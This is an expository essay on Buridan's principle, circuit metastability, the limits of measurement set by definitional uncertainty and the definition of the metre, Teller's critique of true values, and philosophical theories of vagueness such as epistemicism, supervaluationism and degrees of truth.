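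Donkeys that start just left and just right of the midpoint end up at opposite bales, so the final outcome jumps. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais 2017) explains why this jump is compatible with continuity. At any given time, two donkeys that started close enough together are still close together, and the jump appears only in the limit of infinite time.

The proof covers devices in general and has three steps. First, a device's output over time depends continuously on its input. Second, any input can change gradually into any other. Third, an output that shows one decision by time *r* cannot change gradually into one that shows the other by *r* without passing through outputs that show neither. Some input must therefore leave the device undecided at *r*.

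Lamport's modern example is a driver at a railway crossing without a gate, who must cross before the train or wait. When the train comes, a driver who arrived early enough is on the far side, and one who arrived late is on the near side. If the car's position when the train comes depends continuously on when the car arrived, some arrival times put it on the track. Lamport imagines this driver starting to cross, hesitating and switching between the pedals. A driver who has to pass a tree in the middle of the road can avoid hitting it by stopping first, but may then take any length of time to choose a side.

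Lamport also derives a "law of measurement". Let *x* < *y* < *z* be three possible results of a measurement that finishes within a bounded time. If the measurement has some chance of giving a value near *x* and some chance of giving one near *z*, it must also have some chance of giving one near *y*. Otherwise it would decide within a bounded time whether the value was above or below *y*, which the principle rules out. If the law holds, nobody can build an instrument that always finishes within a bounded time and gives readings on both sides of a threshold but never close to it.

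### Three attempted escapes

People who hear of the principle often suggest a third verdict, "cannot tell". The driver, for example, could stop whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross. This replaces one boundary with two, and Lamport replies that the driver must then decide whether the case is unclear, which is another discrete decision based on the same continuous input.

Lamport found the same mistake in a proposal about elections. In 2008 Charles Seife suggested in the *New York Times* settling very close elections by coin toss, to avoid lawsuits over the exact count. In a comment on the history of *Buridan’s Principle*, Lamport grants that counting votes is not quite an instance of the principle, but says that anyone who knows the principle will see the scheme's flaw. If a margin of fewer than 500 votes led to a coin toss, for example, the lawyers would argue over whether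 the margin was 499 or 500.

Random noise, another common suggestion, does not guarantee a decision. In practice nobody can balance a ball on a knife edge, because tiny vibrations make it fall. But if the ball lands at a random position, a vibration is as likely to steady a ball that was about to fall as to knock down one that was balanced. Lamport and Palais treat noise as one more unpredictable input. Noise stops anyone from starving the donkey on purpose, but the donkey can still starve by accident.

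One proposed way around this limit uses quantum mechanics, where some measurements seem to have only two possible results. In a Stern–Gerlach apparatus, a magnet deflects particles up or down according to their spin. Lamport imagines a device that has to report whether a signal is on or off. The signal controls a magnet that sets an electron's spin, and a second magnet then sends the electron towards an upper or a lower detector. Even if the signal is changing at that moment, the electron's spin must come out as up or down, so the device seems to decide on time.

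The procedure can fail because it has a time limit. For the electron to arrive by a deadline, it must start within a limited region. By the uncertainty principle, its momentum then has no upper limit, so it may move too fast for the second magnet to deflect it much and pass between the detectors. In real apparatus, the two beams also overlap. *Distinguishability of apparatus states in quantum measurement in the Stern-Gerlach experiment* calculates that, for one set of conditions, about a quarter of the particles in the upper half have spin down.

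This argument shows only that one particular quantum device fails. Lamport admitted in 1984 that he had no general argument, though he believed that discrete quantum results are not an exception to the principle. A section added in 2012 reports that physicists later analyzed the device and agreed with his conclusion, and that newer theories of quantum measurement may make a general derivation possible.

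### Undecided circuits

Computer engineers call this principle the arbiter problem, after circuits that must pick whichever of two signals came first. A computer regularly checks whether a device such as a keyboard needs attention, and may do so just as the device's signal is changing. If 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", the computer may find 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits treat as "yes" and others as "no".

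According to Lamport's account of *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, engineers knew of the problem in the 1950s, forgot it and rediscovered it in the early 1970s. Many did not believe in it. One reviewer rejected a paper because he was an expert and thought he would have heard of the problem if it were so important. Lamport had similar trouble publishing the general principle. He wrote his paper in 1984, *Science* rejected it after one reviewer suggested that it might be an elaborate joke, and he gave up after a long correspondence with editors at *Nature*. The paper appeared in *Foundations of Physics* in 2012.

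An undecided circuit is in a metastable state, like a ball at the top of a hill. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, shows that the voltage difference inside it grows exponentially, as the donkey's distance from the midpoint did in the model. If a circuit is undecided at time 0, the probability that it still is at time *t* is

*e*<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>,

where *τ* is a property of the circuit, typically some trillionths of a second. Engineers therefore make the computer wait before it uses the signal. In one of Ginosar's examples, a circuit enters the metastable state two million times a second, but waiting a billionth of a second makes failures so rare that the average time between them is 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> years. In another, with low voltage, high temperature and a *τ* ten times longer, the same wait gives a failure about once a minute. Doubling it gives about one a month,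 and tripling it about one in 1,000 years.

The delays can be long enough to measure. Lamport reports that a test circuit designed to search for the inputs that cause the longest delays can make an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond take milliseconds.

A machine can suffer serious damage when two of its parts treat the same signal differently. Ginosar describes a spacecraft that had passed a year of tests when its power supply blew up just before launch. Two circuits had received the same signal, which was neither clearly 0 nor clearly 1. One circuit treated it as 1 and the other as 0, and the mismatch turned on too many units at once.

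Friedrichs, Függer and Lenzen explain in *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) that a 1981 result by Leonard Marino rules out any digital circuit that reliably avoids, resolves or even detects metastability. This means no circuit can reliably return a "cannot tell" verdict. But they show that a circuit can limit the resulting error. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a signal caught between them may have all four digits undecided and could end up as any number from 0 to 15. In a Gray code, where neighbouring numbers differ in a single digit, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so only the first digit is undecided and the result can only be 7 or 8.

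This resembles a soft comparison, since either result is acceptable and the error never exceeds one unit. For some tasks the protection needs little extra circuitry, but *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026) notes that in general it makes circuits exponentially larger. *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (Bund, Leshem and Medina, 2026) extends the question to whole programs and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program and partly undecided input, how many different outputs are possible.

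### Indecision in people

Lamport thought the principle might explain some real accidents, such as a driver hitting a pole after failing to choose a side in time, but nobody has shown that it does. He also found a psychology paper whose formula for decision time rose to infinity as two options became equal. The data fitted the formula well, but the author drew a curve through them that stayed finite and never mentioned the infinity.

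Philosophers have since drawn stronger conclusions about human decisions. Someone who has to choose between two snacks within a minute also faces a continuous range of situations, a discrete choice and a deadline. If the proof applies to people, nobody is guaranteed to decide in time. This may matter for blame, because a driver who fails to brake may have been stuck between two options, and no amount of care could have ruled that out. The driver does not have this excuse for something they did decide to do. Even if the driver is not to blame for failing to brake, the failure could still be wrong.

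Some of this work calls human indecision mathematically provable, which is too strong. The mathematics proves that a person will sometimes decide too late if their behaviour depends continuously on the situation, but nobody has equations for a driver that would establish that continuity. The proof also doesn't show how often such failures happen, so the rate could be one in a thousand decisions or one in a trillion.

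### What the results assume

Lamport grants that no experiment with finite precision can show whether nature is continuous. Such an experiment also can't show that an arbiter has no time limit, since an arbiter that fails to decide within a week might still always decide within a year. He compares the principle to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. Infinitely many other curves fit any set of observations, but the law still predicts those observations well. Similarly, the principle supports the practical prediction that a decision will occasionally take far longer than usual.

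Lamport and Palais say that continuity follows from fairly natural assumptions for devices described by ordinary differential equations, but they know of no general result for partial differential equations. James Anderson and Mohamed Gouda later gave a proof for computer circuits that does not assume continuity.

The result about correctness holds however a device moves, provided that the quantity can take any value in a range and each reading leaves an interval of possible values. It doesn't apply to counts, because there is a gap between 11 siblings and 12, so a procedure can decide "at least 12" in every case. The programming language Clerical can likewise test whole numbers for equality. Digital computers rely on such gaps. They keep the voltages for 0 and 1 in separate ranges and avoid reading a signal while it is changing. The arbiter problem returns when a signal arrives from outside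 at an arbitrary moment.

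## When the object has no single exact length

The proofs about procedures assumed that every rod has one exact length and that the only difficulty is finding it. But at a small enough scale, a real steel rod has no single exact length. A better instrument then stops helping, because nobody has specified exactly which length it should measure.

### A steel rod at smaller and smaller scales

Steel expands by roughly 11.5 micrometres per metre for each degree Celsius it warms. Neighbours in the row of 2,001 rods differed by one micrometre, and a metre of steel grows by that much when it warms by 0.087 °C. "The length of this rod" is therefore not exact to a micrometre until somebody states a temperature. Engineers have agreed on 20 °C, but no real rod has the same temperature throughout. If the temperature of a metre-long rod rises evenly by 0.1 °C from one end to the other, the rod is about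 0.6 micrometres longer than it would be if it were all at the cooler end's temperature. When the rod stands on end, its own weight also shortens it by about 0.2 micrometres.

The two ends of a rod are never exactly parallel. If they are 20 millimetres wide and a hundredth of a degree out of parallel, the rod is 3.5 micrometres longer along one side than the opposite side. Each end also has ridges and hollows, so the length depends on whether one measures from the peaks, the hollows or an average level.

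At the scale of nanometres, the end of the rod has no single exact location. Neighbouring iron atoms are about 0.25 nanometres apart, and they vibrate. A layer of oxide a few nanometres thick covers the steel, and water and oil molecules stick to the oxide. To say where the rod ends, someone would have to decide which of these atoms belong to it and where an atom stops, since an atom's electrons thin out gradually.

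### The smallest uncertainty anyone can reach

JCGM calls the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty, the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". JCGM adds in its notes that this is the smallest uncertainty anyone can achieve in practice for that measurand, and that any change in the descriptive detail changes the definitional uncertainty.

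Reducing the minimum uncertainty therefore requires a better description. Adding "at 20 °C" to "the length of this rod" removes most of the doubt about temperature. A laboratory that measures a one-metre rod at 20.5 °C can then subtract 5.75 micrometres, and a better thermometer can reduce any remaining doubt about the rod's actual temperature. Makers of gauge blocks, the metal blocks that workshops use as length standards, deal with uneven ends in the same way, by specifying the distance from the centre of one face to a flat plate pressed against the other. This settles which line to measure along but leaves open which atoms count as part of the block.

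Suppose that the description of a rod leaves a definitional uncertainty of 0.5 micrometres, stated as a standard deviation. If it is independent of the instrument's own uncertainty, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With the 95 per cent rule, the undecided band around a threshold then shrinks as follows:

| Instrument's uncertainty (µm) | Combined uncertainty (µm) | Band to each side (µm) | Band if the length were exact (µm) |
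|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.01 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 2.2 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 0.196 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.0196 |

The first tenfold improvement is worth almost as much as it would be for an exact length. The last one is worth almost nothing.

An object with no single exact length can be a borderline case even when the threshold is sharp and the instrument measures perfectly. Suppose a rod measures 999.999 millimetres along its shortest line from end to end and 1000.002 along its longest. Whether it is "at least one metre" long depends on which line counts. The vagueness is in "the length of this rod", since "at least one metre" contains no vague word like "tall". A buyer can remove the vagueness for this rod by writing "along its shortest line" into the order, and the rod then falls short of the threshold.

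### From a bar to the speed of light

The metre itself has had similar problems. In the 1790s French scientists defined it as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator through Paris. According to EPFL, the Swiss technical university, they assumed that the earth's flattening was 1/334 and issued the standard as a platinum bar. The bar was about 0.2 millimetres shorter than the definition required. Later metrologists kept the bar's length and dropped the link to the earth.

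| Period | Definition of the metre | Typical doubt in one metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1960 | Distance between two lines on a platinum–iridium bar at 0 °C | 0.1 micrometres |
| 1960–1983 | 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of an orange-red light from krypton-86 | 4 nanometres |
| Since 1983 | Distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second | 0.02 nanometres with a common laboratory laser |

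The bar of 1889 gave every country the same unit to copy, and its makers chose an alloy that hardly wears or corrodes. But there was only one such bar, and the lines on it had the width Russell complained of. If it shrank, nobody could say it had become shorter than a metre, because it was a metre by definition.

The krypton definition removed the dependence on a single object. Any laboratory could produce the light, and one krypton-86 atom is like another. However, the light covers a narrow range of wavelengths, and because this range is slightly lopsided, its centre depends on the method used to find it. By the 1970s lasers had become steadier than the krypton lamp, so the standard was less exact than the instruments metrologists wanted to check against it.

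The 1983 definition of the metre fixes the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second. A laboratory can measure a laser's frequency, divide the speed of light by it to get the wavelength, and then count wavelengths along an object. Better lasers can now determine the metre more accurately without a new definition. For a widely used red laser locked to iodine vapour, the frequency is uncertain by about 2 parts in 100 billion, or 0.02 nanometres in a metre, which is less than a tenth of the spacing between iron atoms. Lasers that serve as optical atomic clocks do far better, at about 2 parts in 10<sup>16</sup>, close to the limit that the present definition of the second allows. These figures apply to light in a vacuum. Anyone who measures a rod in air also has to correct for the air, which shortens the wavelength by about 0.03 per cent.

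The definition leaves open mostly the second, which metrologists define by counting 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from caesium atoms. They are still revising this part of the system. *Practical realization of the definition of some important units*, a collection of guides from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), includes a 2026 version for the metre. The General Conference on Weights and Measures, which makes the final decisions about the units, discussed a future redefinition of the second in October 2026, according to *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (Luo, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua.

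Scharp (2017), in *On the indeterminacy of the meter*, argues that the present metre is probably not exact even in principle. Together, the definitions of the metre and the second make a metre the distance light travels in 30 and 14,204,145/21,413,747 caesium periods. Many theories that try to combine gravity with quantum mechanics imply a smallest possible length, about 1.6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, and a corresponding smallest duration. If every duration is a whole number of these smallest durations, a caesium period can be divided into 21,413,747 equal parts only if it contains a multiple of 21,413,747 of them, and the chance of that is one in 21,413,747.

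Scharp's argument depends on physics that nobody has confirmed, and Scharp shows that new definitions could avoid the problem. The gap is also far too small to affect the sorting of any rod. It matters to philosophers of language who hold that "one metre long" is perfectly precise. The unit stopped being the main difficulty in measuring steel long ago, and where a rod ends is now much less certain than how long a metre is.

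### Teller's argument

In *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, the philosopher Paul Teller extends the problem from rods to all physical quantities. Suppose somebody measures the temperature of a glass of water and calls the result accurate to a tenth of a degree. This seems to mean that the water has some true temperature, such as 20.258743… °C, and that the result is within a tenth of a degree of it. Teller calls this view traditional measurement accuracy realism and argues that it fails because "the temperature of the water in this glass" does not pick out any one number.

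Teller's claim about language is that nothing in the way people use the words, or in the circumstances, connects the words to one exact value. Teller does not deny that nature contains quantities with exact values, and the claim is not that people cannot find those values out. Teller argues separately for concrete quantities, units and the quantities of physical theory.

Temperature and speed can also lack a single exact value. The water in a glass is slightly warmer in some places than in others. One could define its temperature by the average energy of its molecules, but that average fluctuates. Another of Teller's examples is how fast sound travelled through the air inside the Sydney Opera House on 1 January 2013, at 8 pm. This description leaves open whether the vestibule counts, the doors are shut, and there is an audience. Even within the auditorium, the speed varies from place to place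 with the temperature.

Describing a kind of thing instead of a particular object does not give the quantity a single exact value either. JCGM's guide to uncertainty uses the example of the speed of sound in dry air of a stated composition and pressure at 273.15 kelvins. Teller reads that temperature as "273.15, give or take 0.005". Sound travels about 3 millimetres per second faster at the top of this range than at its centre, so the description covers many speeds. If the description means exactly 273.15 kelvins everywhere, no real air fits it. According to the guide, a complete description of a measurand (the quantity to be measured) would require an infinite amount of information.

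Teller wrote when the kilogram was still defined as the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris, which gained contaminants from the air and lost material to scratches. Metrologists replaced that definition in 2019, so his example no longer applies, and neither does Russell's rod. The definition of the second is a harder case for the realist. It refers to a caesium atom at rest at absolute zero, a temperature nothing can reach. Because of quantum mechanics, the atom's radiation also covers a small range of frequencies. The definition therefore describes an idealised atom, and we can imagine removing the idealisations in more than one way. The metre depends on the second, so it has the same problem.

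**Theoretical quantities.** Physicists explain what "mass" means by its role in a theory, and all current theories are idealised. Newtonian mass does not depend on speed, relativistic mass does, and mass in quantum field theory depends on how one probes the particle. Length has also changed, because quantum mechanics represents position by an operator, a mathematical rule that acts on a system's state, instead of by a single number. Teller expects later theories to change these quantities again. The only firm requirement for a new theory is to preserve the successes of the old one, and theories that treat mass very differently can meet it.

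The case from concrete quantities is the most convincing, because anyone can check it with a glass of water and a good thermometer. The argument about units is weaker. A definition can refer to an undisturbed atom even if no such atom exists, just as "the height this child would reach with enough food" can refer to a height that nobody reaches. Teller answers that there may be several equally good candidates for what the undisturbed atom would do. That is possible, but Teller does not show that the candidates differ by an amount anyone could ever detect.

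### Why an exact interval does not help

Replacing the exact value with an interval, such as 20.2 to 20.3 °C for the water's temperature, usually still assumes an exact value, because people mean that the true value lies somewhere in the interval. If they mean instead that every number in the interval is "close enough", they have to say what those numbers are close to.

A more careful version collects all the ways of making the description exact. For the speed of sound, one would calculate the speed at every exact temperature and pressure that the description allows, and let the interval contain all the results. Teller objects that "speed" is not exact either. The speed at an instant is an idealisation, and using an average instead requires choosing which average. A pulse of sound also has two speeds, one for the individual waves and one for the pulse as a whole.

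For units, it is unclear even what to collect. When Teller wrote, laboratories could say that their standards for the second were accurate to five parts in 10<sup>15</sup>. In practice this meant that separately built standards agreed that closely, and the figure does not identify an interval in nature. For theoretical quantities, one would need to know how far present theories are from a final theory, which nobody has.

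An interval works better for the rod than these examples suggest. One can measure along every line between the two ends and report the shortest and longest results. But someone has to decide whether to include a line that starts on a burr or a speck of oxide. The range of reasonable lengths has no exact ends, so this is another case of higher-order vagueness.

Teller compares asking for an object's exact length to asking exactly when John arrived home. A security camera shows that he switched off the engine at 4:59:32, came through the door at 5:00:02 and hung up his hat at 5:00:05. Any of these times would do for almost any purpose, and 5:00:00 would be the obvious choice. There is no exact set of acceptable times, and which ones will do is a practical question.

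### Treating the value as exact anyway

In Teller's view, people can still talk about true values by treating the water as if it had one exact temperature, just as an engineer treats a table as perfectly flat. Strictly speaking, this is false, but it is harmless as long as the differences it ignores do not matter. The error in a measurement is then the difference between the measured temperature and the temperature the water would have in the simplified world that our theories describe.

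To know when this is safe, Teller relies on a condition from the philosopher Eran Tal, who studied how metrologists evaluate atomic clocks. Tal's robustness condition applies when people measure the same quantity by several sufficiently different processes. The uncertainties they state are adequate if and only if:

1. the results differ by no more than those uncertainties allow, and
2. the uncertainties come from appropriate models of each process, where the best current theories decide what is appropriate.

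Suppose one laboratory measures a rod with a laser and reports 1000.0003 millimetres, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0002. Another measures it with a probe that touches its ends and reports 1000.0011, with an uncertainty of 0.0005. The results differ by 0.0008 millimetres. If the errors are independent, the 95 per cent rule allows up to 0.0011, so the results meet the first requirement. If the second laboratory had claimed an uncertainty of 0.0001, the rule would have allowed only 0.0004, and at least one laboratory would have had to look for something it had missed. The probe might be squeezing the rod, or the two methods might be measuring slightly different lengths.

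Without the condition's second requirement, laboratories could always agree by stating huge uncertainties. If the condition did not also require different processes, two tapes copied from the same worn original would agree because they share its error.

Tal's condition does not mention a true value, so realists can accept it too. Teller uses the condition for his own purpose, and notes that Tal never considers whether the realist's assumption might fail.

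### The realist's reply

A realist can answer that laser light and a metal probe have little in common, so if they give the same length to within a micrometre, the simplest explanation is that the rod has a length close to that. Teller accepts part of this, writing that metrologists have to work very hard to get their standards to agree, so something objective must constrain them. Teller and the realist disagree about whether that something is a single value.

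Realists also say that successive theories describe the same quantity more and more accurately. Newton's mechanics follows from Einstein's at speeds far below that of light, which suggests that both men were describing the same quantity. Teller replies that recovering the old numbers in a special case does not make the new idea a refinement of the old one.

A modest realism is enough for sorting objects by a threshold, and Teller's argument does not refute it. If every reasonable way of measuring a rod gives more than 1000 millimetres, the rod is more than a metre long, and this is a fact about the rod. Teller agrees that the difference between reasonable and unreasonable values is objective. Whether a rod is more than a metre long has no answer only when the reasonable values fall on both sides of the threshold, and for ordinary steel rods this happens only within a few micrometres of it.

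### A dispute over the definition of uncertainty

Metrologists also disagree about true values. JCGM's 1993 guide defined measurement uncertainty as a parameter, such as a standard deviation, that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured. Its 2023 guide instead describes uncertainty as the doubt that remains about "the true value". In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) call this a radical change. They belong to the JCGM working group that maintains the official vocabulary of metrology, but they wrote on their own behalf.

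One of their objections is that doubt is a state of mind, whereas laboratories need a number to calculate with. They ask whether any metrologist would want to replace a list of standard deviations with a list of doubts. Another is that the old definition concerned values that people assign, while the new one concerns a truth that they generally cannot know. Their third objection follows from definitional uncertainty. "The true value" implies that there is exactly one, but most everyday measurands have no unique true value, so the new definition, taken literally, would not apply to them.

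Possolo (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, defends the change. The new wording comes from a guide Possolo wrote for NIST in 2015, which added that a probability distribution over the possible values describes the uncertainty completely. Walter Bich, who leads JCGM's working group on the uncertainty guide, gave two further reasons in the slides for a public webinar in July 2025, *Measurement uncertainty* (Bich, 2025). Bich argues that the old definition is too easy to confuse with that of standard uncertainty, which is one particular number. It also fits poorly with modern measurements that produce several quantities at once or rely on algorithms, where no single parameter can describe the spread.

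By then the proposed wording had changed to "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". JCGM explained in a note that the word "true" was redundant. The new wording does not answer the third objection, because "the value" still implies that there is only one value.

A single parameter is too narrow, as Mari and colleagues agree, and they suggest "mathematical entity" instead. But a probability distribution over possible values is best suited to describing ignorance of one value. If a rod's length varies by 3 micrometres across its ends, that variation would remain even if the laboratory knew everything about the rod. A laboratory can combine the variation with its ignorance in one figure, as in the table above, but a customer then cannot tell how much a better instrument would reduce the figure.

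The dispute has held up the fourth edition of the vocabulary. About 450 people answered a poll at the webinar, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). Two thirds favoured the new definition, but half said they needed more justification for it. The vocabulary group then kept the old definition in its draft. In January 2026 JCGM decided to put this draft to a six-month vote of its member organisations and to save any substantial technical comments for a later edition. Two members, the standards bodies ISO and IEC, scheduled their own ballot on ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* from 21 April to 14 July 2026. To allow for different views of true values, the draft defines error and accuracy by reference values, of which true values are only one kind. If the members approve the draft, the committee's vocabulary and its 2023 guide will describe uncertainty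 in incompatible ways.

### Two thousandths of a second

At the 1972 Olympics in Munich, Gunnar Larsson of Sweden and Tim McKee of the United States finished the 400-metre individual medley in the same time to a hundredth of a second, 4:31.98. Officials then looked at the thousandths. Larsson had 4:31.981 and McKee 4:31.983, so Larsson won the gold medal by 0.002 seconds.

Larsson's average speed was 1.47 metres per second. At that speed, a swimmer covers about 3 millimetres in 0.002 seconds, the winning margin. The race was eight lengths of a 50-metre pool, so if McKee's lane was just 0.4 millimetres longer than Larsson's, the extra distance would account for the whole margin. Builders do not make pools that exactly. The international swimming federation's rules long allowed a lane to be up to 3 centimetres too long, which could add 24 centimetres over eight lengths. Swimming that extra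 distance at Larsson's speed takes 0.16 seconds, about 80 times the winning margin.

A better clock could not have helped, because it was unclear what to measure. Larsson won if the winner is whoever touches the wall first, regardless of the lengths of the lanes, provided that the touch pads responded alike. But if the winner is whoever swims 400 metres faster, the result depends on the lengths of the two lanes, which nobody had measured to a fraction of a millimetre.

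The federation later stopped using thousandths of a second to separate swimmers, and those whose times are equal to the hundredth now share the place. Nancy Hogshead and Carrie Steinseifer both won gold in the 100-metre freestyle in 1984, and three men shared the silver medal in the 100-metre butterfly in 2016.

The new rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Larsson swam about 15 millimetres in a hundredth of a second, so a lane 1.8 millimetres longer than another would add about a hundredth of a second over eight lengths. That difference is well within the 3 centimetres that the rules allowed. Rounding also creates new thresholds, since two swimmers 0.002 seconds apart can still be given times that differ by a hundredth.

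## Is the boundary unknown, undrawn or a matter of degree?

Suppose an error-free height gauge shows that a man is 1800 millimetres tall in a specified posture and at a specified time of day, since people shrink slightly between morning and evening. We then know whether he is at least one metre tall, at least 1.8 metres tall or exactly 1.8 metres tall, but we still do not know whether he is tall. Measurement error cannot explain this doubt, because we already know his exact height.

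The gauge also settles every comparison between two people. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, points out that "taller than" is exact even though "tall" is vague. If Kim is 1.75 metres tall and Lee is 1.745, Kim is taller than Lee. But it would be odd to pick Kim out as "the tall one" unless Lee were much shorter, say 1.5 metres.

In one analysis that Kennedy describes, "tall" means "having a height of at least *d*", where the context supplies *d*. "At least one metre" has the same form with the number filled in. Most theories of vagueness can be read as proposals about *d*. It might have one exact value that nobody can know, many acceptable values, or a value that changes from one judgement to the next. In degree theories, there is no single cut-off, and people can be tall to a greater or lesser degree.

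### An exact boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicism is the view that "tall" has an exact boundary and that nobody can know where it is. Williamson, its best-known defender, holds in *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997) that a statement about a borderline case is true or false but we cannot know which. Ofra Magidor's *Epistemicism and the Sorites Paradox* (2019) applies this to "tall", so that everybody either is or isn't tall and the change comes at one exact height. On this view, "tall" is the same kind of category as "at least one metre", except that we don't know its boundary.

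The main attraction of epistemicism is that it leaves ordinary logic unchanged. In that logic, anyone who rejects the tolerance premise must accept that a single millimetre makes the difference somewhere, and epistemicists accept this.

Williamson explains our ignorance by a margin for error. Suppose an observer judges heights by eye and would say the same about any two men within 20 millimetres of each other. The observer correctly judges that a man of 1810 millimetres is at least 1800 millimetres tall, but would have said the same of a man of 1795. The judgement is therefore right by luck and is not knowledge. The observer can know that a man is at least 1800 millimetres tall only if the man is at least 1820.

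A perfect gauge removes that source of error. For "tall", however, Williamson finds another one in the word itself:

1. Suppose that "tall" has an exact boundary *c*, which depends on how all the speakers of the language use the word.
2. They could easily have used it slightly differently, which would have moved the boundary up or down by as much as some amount *m*.
3. Nobody would have noticed the move, so a speaker who calls a certain man tall would still have called him tall.
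4. The speaker knows that he is tall only if the same words could not easily have been false.
5. The speaker therefore knows this only if his height is at least *c* + *m*.

If *c* were 1803 millimetres and *m* were 20, a man of 1810 millimetres would be tall, but nobody could know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson compares the boundary to the weather months ahead, which depends on too many small causes for anyone to predict.

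The result looks like the tolerance premise but is weaker:

- **Tolerance premise:** if a man of *n* millimetres is tall, so is a man of *n* − 1.
- **Margin for error:** if someone *knows* that a man of *n* millimetres is tall, then a man of *n* − 1 is tall.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, Williamson argues that margin-for-error principles generate no paradox. Applying the principle once shows that the shorter man is tall, but not that anyone knows he is, and the next step needs that knowledge as a premise. Knowing that one knows someone is tall requires a second margin, so the person's height must be at least *c* + 2*m*. The boundary around the clear cases is therefore also hard to locate, which is how an epistemicist explains higher-order vagueness.

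Margins for error closely resemble an instrument's limited resolution. Both leave a band around an exact boundary where a right answer exists but the available method cannot find it. A laboratory can narrow the band for rods by buying a better instrument. But the width of the band for "tall" depends on how sensitive the word's meaning is to the habits of millions of people, and a height gauge does not measure that sensitivity.

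The argument explains why nobody could find the boundary but gives no reason to believe there is one, as Crispin Wright objects in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021). Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the explanation itself fails when the quantity in question could not easily have been different. If nothing could easily have made a pillar shorter than 2 metres, the belief that it is at least 2 metres tall could not easily have been false, even if the pillar barely reaches that height. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for the sake of argument that words have exact boundaries but still find Williamson's explanation of our ignorance unsatisfactory. That explanation depends on treating a condition like step 4 as a requirement for knowledge.

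Many philosophers find it incredible that loose habits of speech could set a boundary at one exact millimetre. Williamson replies that if nothing makes a statement true, it is false, so there can be a boundary without anyone having chosen it. Hartry Field has pointed out that nobody could rationally fear having just passed the boundary of "old", which suggests that competent speakers know there isn't one. An epistemicist can answer that someone who bets, for each day in turn, that a person won't become old that day must lose one of the bets, or the person would never become old.

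Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, keeps the claim that every borderline statement is true or false but gives up the single boundary. In Watson's model, the heights that count as tall are scattered at random through the borderline range, among heights that do not. No single millimetre then separates the tall from the not tall, but a man could stop being tall by growing. Watson also argues that our intuitions support only a loose version of the tolerance premise, in which "Speeds a tiny bit different than a fast one are still fast" allows for exceptions, as "dogs bark" does.

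### True wherever one draws the line

Supervaluationists say the boundary is undrawn. Speakers' habits rule out some cut-offs for "tall", such as 120 centimetres, but leave many acceptable ones. In this theory, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words exact, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither.

Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for calling a man tall run from 175 to 185 centimetres. A man of 190 is tall and a man of 170 is not. A man of 180 is tall by some cut-offs and not by others, so "he is tall" is neither true nor false. "He is tall or he is not tall" is still true of him, because every cut-off puts him on one side or the other. "At least one metre" has only one acceptable cut-off, so under the theory it is either true or false in every case.

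The supervaluationist's rule for applying a vague word resembles the rule for sorting rods by a range of possible lengths. A laboratory passes a rod when every length within the range around its reading is above the threshold. A supervaluationist calls a man tall when his height is above every acceptable threshold. The laboratory is allowing for ignorance about the rod's length, which a better instrument reduces, while the supervaluationist is allowing for the fact that nobody has chosen one of the acceptable thresholds.

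The theory also explains why "taller than" is exact. In an analysis by Hans Kamp that Kennedy sets out, Kim is taller than Lee if every acceptable cut-off that makes Lee tall also makes Kim tall, and at least one makes Kim tall but not Lee. A difference of 5 millimetres is enough, because some possible cut-off falls between their heights.

The sorites argument fails because its tolerance premise is false on every acceptable cut-off. If the cut-off is 180 centimetres, the premise fails between 180 and 179.9, and if it is 181, it fails between 181 and 180.9. The supervaluationist must therefore say that there is a height at which one millimetre makes the difference, but that no particular height is definitely the one. Critics struggle to see what "there is" means here.

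Supervaluationism keeps the theorems of ordinary logic, but not all its methods of proof. Ordinarily, showing that a statement cannot be true shows that it is false, but under supervaluationism it may be neither. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the principle that "he is tall" is true exactly when he is tall. If that principle held, "he is tall or he is not" would imply that "he is tall" is either true or false, even in a borderline case.

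### Numbers between false and true

Degree theorists replace the gap with a scale, on which "He is tall" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. If the degree rises evenly from 0 at 175 centimetres to 1 at 185, a man of 180 is tall to degree 0.5, and each millimetre changes the degree by 0.01. A common rule subtracts that change from 1, which makes "If a man of 1800 millimetres is tall, so is a man of 1799" true to degree 0.99. Each one-millimetre step of the sorites argument lowers the degree only slightly, but a hundred steps down from 185 centimetres lower it from 1 to 0. For "at least one metre", the single step that crosses the threshold lowers it from 1 to 0.

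Degrees of truth can give implausible results when they are combined. In the usual system, "not" turns a degree *x* into 1 − *x*, "and" takes the lower of two degrees, and "or" takes the higher. If the man of 180 centimetres is tall to degree 0.5, "He is tall and he is not tall" is therefore half true, although it looks like a contradiction. Similarly, someone unwilling to say that a man is tall, or that he is of average height, may be willing to say that he is one or the other. But if each claim is true to degree 0.5, the "or" statement is also true to degree 0.5, so it is no truer than either claim alone.

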